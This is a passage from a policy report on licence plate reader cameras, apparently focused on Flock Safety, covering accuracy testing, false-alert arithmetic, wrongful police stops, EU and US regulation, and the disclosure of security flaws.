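The theft test should use both a running camera and one without power, because a running camera has already unlocked its storage. The laboratory should also report how quickly the server cancels a stolen camera's access. A town may not have the right to run this test on the cameras it uses. Flock Safety, for example, says it owns and maintains the cameras it provides to customers, so buyers with similar terms should include permission for the test in the contract.

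### Tests in service

An update can change the results, so the operator should run the old and new models on the same saved pictures before installing the new one everywhere. A person should also read a random sample of plates each month, including pictures in which the software found no number. In a sample of 500, a 1 per cent error rate would produce about five errors and a 3 per cent rate about 15, so the sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

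A technician can occasionally cover a lens without warning the control room. This shows whether anyone responds, which a laboratory test can't. The operator should delete the sampled pictures after checking them, or the tests will create another record of innocent drivers' movements.

### From misreads to false alerts

If a camera as busy as the stolen Flock unit, with 3,300 vehicles a day, misread 1 per cent of them, it would record 33 wrong numbers a day. Plates with three letters and four digits allow 26³ × 10⁴ = 175.76 million combinations. If the errors fell evenly over all of these and the hot list held 100,000 plates, 1,000 cameras would produce

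1,000 × 33 × 100,000 ÷ 175,760,000 ≈ 19 false alerts a day.

If one passing vehicle in 10,000 were on the list, the network would also produce about 330 true alerts a day, and roughly one alert in 18 would be false.

Real misreads aren't spread evenly across all possible plate numbers. A misread usually changes one or two characters, often to similar-looking ones, so the result tends to resemble plates from the same region and series. If only 30 million of the possible numbers were in use, every misread produced one of them, and the hot list contained no others, the same cameras would produce 110 false alerts a day, a quarter of the total. However, a misread that drops a character can't match a full-length plate if the system requires an exact match.

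The same error can also affect one driver repeatedly. A commuter whose plate differs from a wanted one by a single easily confused character might pass four cameras twice a day and trigger up to eight false alerts. These alerts would barely change the average error rate across the network, but the commuter would face repeated stops.

Impersonation doesn't fit this calculation because the attacker chooses which wrong number the camera reads. If misreads were spread evenly across all possible numbers, a particular number would appear about once in 176 million errors, whereas the SPAR impersonation rim produced its chosen number in about one photograph in seven. An attacker who picks a number on the hot list could cause an alert whenever the attack worked, however low the ordinary error rate.

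A count of false alerts doesn't include disrupted reads either. At a 1 per cent error rate, the cameras would miss about three of the 330 wanted vehicles a day by accident. A driver who can reliably disrupt reads could avoid alerts, and the operator would see only a blank or an ordinary-looking number.

### Wrongful stops and human checks

In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped the car reviewer Joel Feder because of a typing error made in California. Four police cars boxed him in, he writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* (Feder, 2026). He was driving a Range Rover with the manufacturer's plate 34 10 DTM, on which the middle digits are smaller than the rest.

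The error began when a California studio lost a different plate, 34 03 DTM. Jalopnik reports that the national crime database listed it as 34 DTM, and as stolen instead of lost. A Flock spokesman said that the software had searched for the characters in the entry and found them, and that nobody had configured it to reject a plate with extra characters. It is unclear whether the plate reader skipped the small digits or the matching software ignored them. An acceptance test should include plates like these.

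With two digits missing, the entry could match 100 different plates of the form 34 ## DTM. It soon led police to stop another reviewer, Tim Esterdahl, in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. He had read Feder's story and could explain the mistake, but the stop still lasted an hour because the police computer had no record of the vehicle's identification number.

Flock told CBS News for *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen* that police shouldn't stop a car because of an alert alone and should look for other evidence too. That is sound advice, but officers can follow it properly only if the alert shows whether the match is full or partial. Jalopnik found no sign that the system made this distinction.

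People can also misjudge a correct read. Marx and Hargrove (2026), in *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man*, report that a man spent a month in jail after police misinterpreted a plate-reader hit, although he had been five miles from the crime. According to CBS News' *Sen. Josh Hawley introduces bill aimed at stopping abuse of Flock cameras*, a Florida woman, Lindsey Isaacs, was jailed over a fatal crash after her Dodge Durango was misidentified on a Flock camera. A more accurate plate reader might not have kept either person out of jail.

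In 2009, a licence plate reader in a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's plate, and the wrong number matched a stolen vehicle. The photo was too blurry for the officer in the car to confirm the number. Another officer stopped Green without checking the whole plate, although she was driving a Lexus and the stolen vehicle was a GMC truck. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court allowed her lawsuit to proceed.

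These cases show that officers sometimes act before making an adequate check, but there is no known published rate. Short mistaken stops rarely reach a newspaper or a court. Operators could measure the rate by having the alert system log whether the officer opened the picture before responding.

A better check would have a person type the number from the picture before seeing the software's answer, since people who have seen an answer may accept it too readily. The person should then compare the state, make and colour with the hot-list entry. People could still read most of RoLMA's altered plates, so this check would probably catch many plates altered with computed patterns. At 30 seconds each, checking the example's 349 daily alerts from 1,000 cameras would take about three hours a day in total.

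The human check should also cover the database entry. Under the FBI's rules for the national database, police must confirm a match with the agency that made the entry before they arrest a wanted person or seize stolen property. They can still stop a car before confirming the match, which is dangerous if officers approach it expecting a thief.

### What the rules require

European rules address device security most directly, while American rules mostly concern the data. None of the rules below sets a maximum success rate for adversarial patterns or a standard way to test plate readers against them.

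| Rule or standard | Scope for plate cameras | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products sold in the EU, except those made exclusively for defence or national security | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU radio equipment rules | Cameras with a radio connection that can communicate over the internet | Security duties since 1 August 2025 |
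| EU AI Act, Article 15 | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its Annex III |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Consumer devices; a camera buyer can require it by contract | Current edition published in September 2024 |
| FBI CJIS Security Policy | American agencies and contractors that handle protected criminal-justice data | In force; multi-factor login compulsory since 1 October 2024 |
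| British national ANPR standards | Police and other law-enforcement systems that supply or use national ANPR data | In force |

The Cyber Resilience Act has the widest effect. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect stored data and handle flaws throughout a stated support period. They must already report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of learning about them and give more detail within 72 hours, including for older products.

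The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That could include a plate reader's susceptibility to a printed rim, but it isn't settled whether regulators will read it that way. If they do, a manufacturer that learned that drivers were using a pattern that works might have to report the weakness as it would a software flaw.

EN 18031 is a set of standards that manufacturers can use to show that they meet the radio equipment rules. The European Commission accepted it in January 2025 with restrictions, including that following the standard isn't enough to show compliance if a user can choose not to set a password. The rules don't cover cameras with only a wired connection, and equipment covered by the EU's electronic toll directive is exempt from the rules' personal-data requirement.

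Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing altered plates. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and the threats it lists include inputs designed to make a model err, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. The manufacturer must state the system's accuracy and choose suitable protections. But the article sets no minimum performance level, so a manufacturer could describe a defence without showing that it stops an adaptive attack.

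Ordinary plate reading probably doesn't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers biometric identification and certain police uses, such as profiling people during an investigation or assessing the reliability of evidence. A number plate is not biometric data, and comparing it with a list doesn't clearly fit either of those police uses. A system that uses travel histories to profile drivers might qualify, even if it gets its data from the same cameras. Whether Article 15 applies can therefore depend on how the rest of the system uses the plate data.

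ETSI EN 303 645, a standard for consumer devices, bans universal default passwords and requires a way to report flaws. It doesn't cover police cameras, but either provision would have ruled out some of the weaknesses found in plate cameras or made them easier to report. The CJIS policy matters most when a camera stores a hot list drawn from FBI data. A roadside pole is not a physically secure location, so the policy requires encryption there. The British standards set separate minimum rates for capturing plates and reading them correctly, which is more useful to a buyer than one combined figure, but these rates cover only normal operation.

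### American proposals

The United States has no specific federal framework for police use of plate readers, only general laws and rules that vary by state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026). California, for example, requires reasonable technical and physical safeguards for plate data.

On 3 November 2025, US Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Flock's security (Wyden, 2025). Their letter concerns customer accounts, not the cameras. They wrote that thieves had stolen passwords for at least 35 accounts, and argued that failing to require multi-factor authentication is probably an unfair business practice. Flock has since made multi-factor authentication compulsory, and there is no public sign that the FTC has acted on the request.

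On 16 September 2026, two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act, which remains a proposal. Constantin reports that it would use highway funding to push states to restrict plate readers.

Senator Josh Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act bears more directly on devices because it would require the data to be encrypted. As the stolen Flock camera showed, that requirement could achieve little without rules about encryption keys. A useful rule would require testers to try to recover the data from a stolen unit.

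MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Unveil Bill to Ban Federal Use of License Plate Readers* reports that another bill, the Ban Flock Act of 2 October 2026, would still let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, test commercial plate readers. Buyers now lack comparable results for altered plates and moving cars, and NIST could use its tests to publish them.

### Support periods and the disclosure of flaws

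The Cyber Resilience Act requires a support period of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. A manufacturer that sells a camera in the EU in December 2027 will therefore normally have to provide security updates until at least December 2032. If the camera is likely to stay in use for ten years, the support period should reflect that.

The contract should give an end date for security updates to the processor's software, the operating system and the models, because any of them can become unsupported before the camera wears out. SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation’s Largest Private Surveillance Network* points out that Flock's roadside computing box runs Android 13 while its plate cameras run Android 8.1. The two devices use different processors, and the older one may lack the drivers for a newer Android version, so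 the difference does not prove the website's claim that Flock can supply modern software when it chooses. If the drivers are missing, the camera needs new hardware, and the contract should say who pays for it.

Flock says that customers don't need to do anything about the flaws described in Gaines's white paper because it will repair the devices itself. This spares small police departments work they may lack the skill to do, and customers can't forget to install an update. But they have to take the company's word that the flaws are fixed. They should ask for a list of known flaws that gives the software version fixing each one, and for a laboratory to check a sample of cameras.

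Disclosure programmes give researchers a way to report flaws before publishing them. According to SimeonOnSecurity, Gaines first reported flaws to Flock in February 2025, about nine months before his white paper. Many researchers give vendors only 90 days. Flock says it registered the flaws with MITRE and has adopted CISA's secure-design pledge.

SimeonOnSecurity rejects Flock's complaint that stegan0gram hadn't used its disclosure programme, because fixes for the operating-system flaws had been public for years, so Flock didn't need an outsider to report the flaws. That argument works for the old flaws but not for the shared key, which Flock could have started replacing before publication if the hackers had reported it privately.

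American researchers have only partial legal protection. Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. A copyright exemption that runs until October 2027 also allows researchers to bypass software locks on lawfully acquired devices.

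That condition matters for leased cameras. Taking one from a pole is theft, and a researcher who buys one second-hand, as Gaines did, might have to prove that the seller had the right to sell it. A manufacturer could avoid such disputes by lending cameras to qualified researchers, promising in writing not to sue them for good-faith work, and letting them publish their findings after a fixed time.
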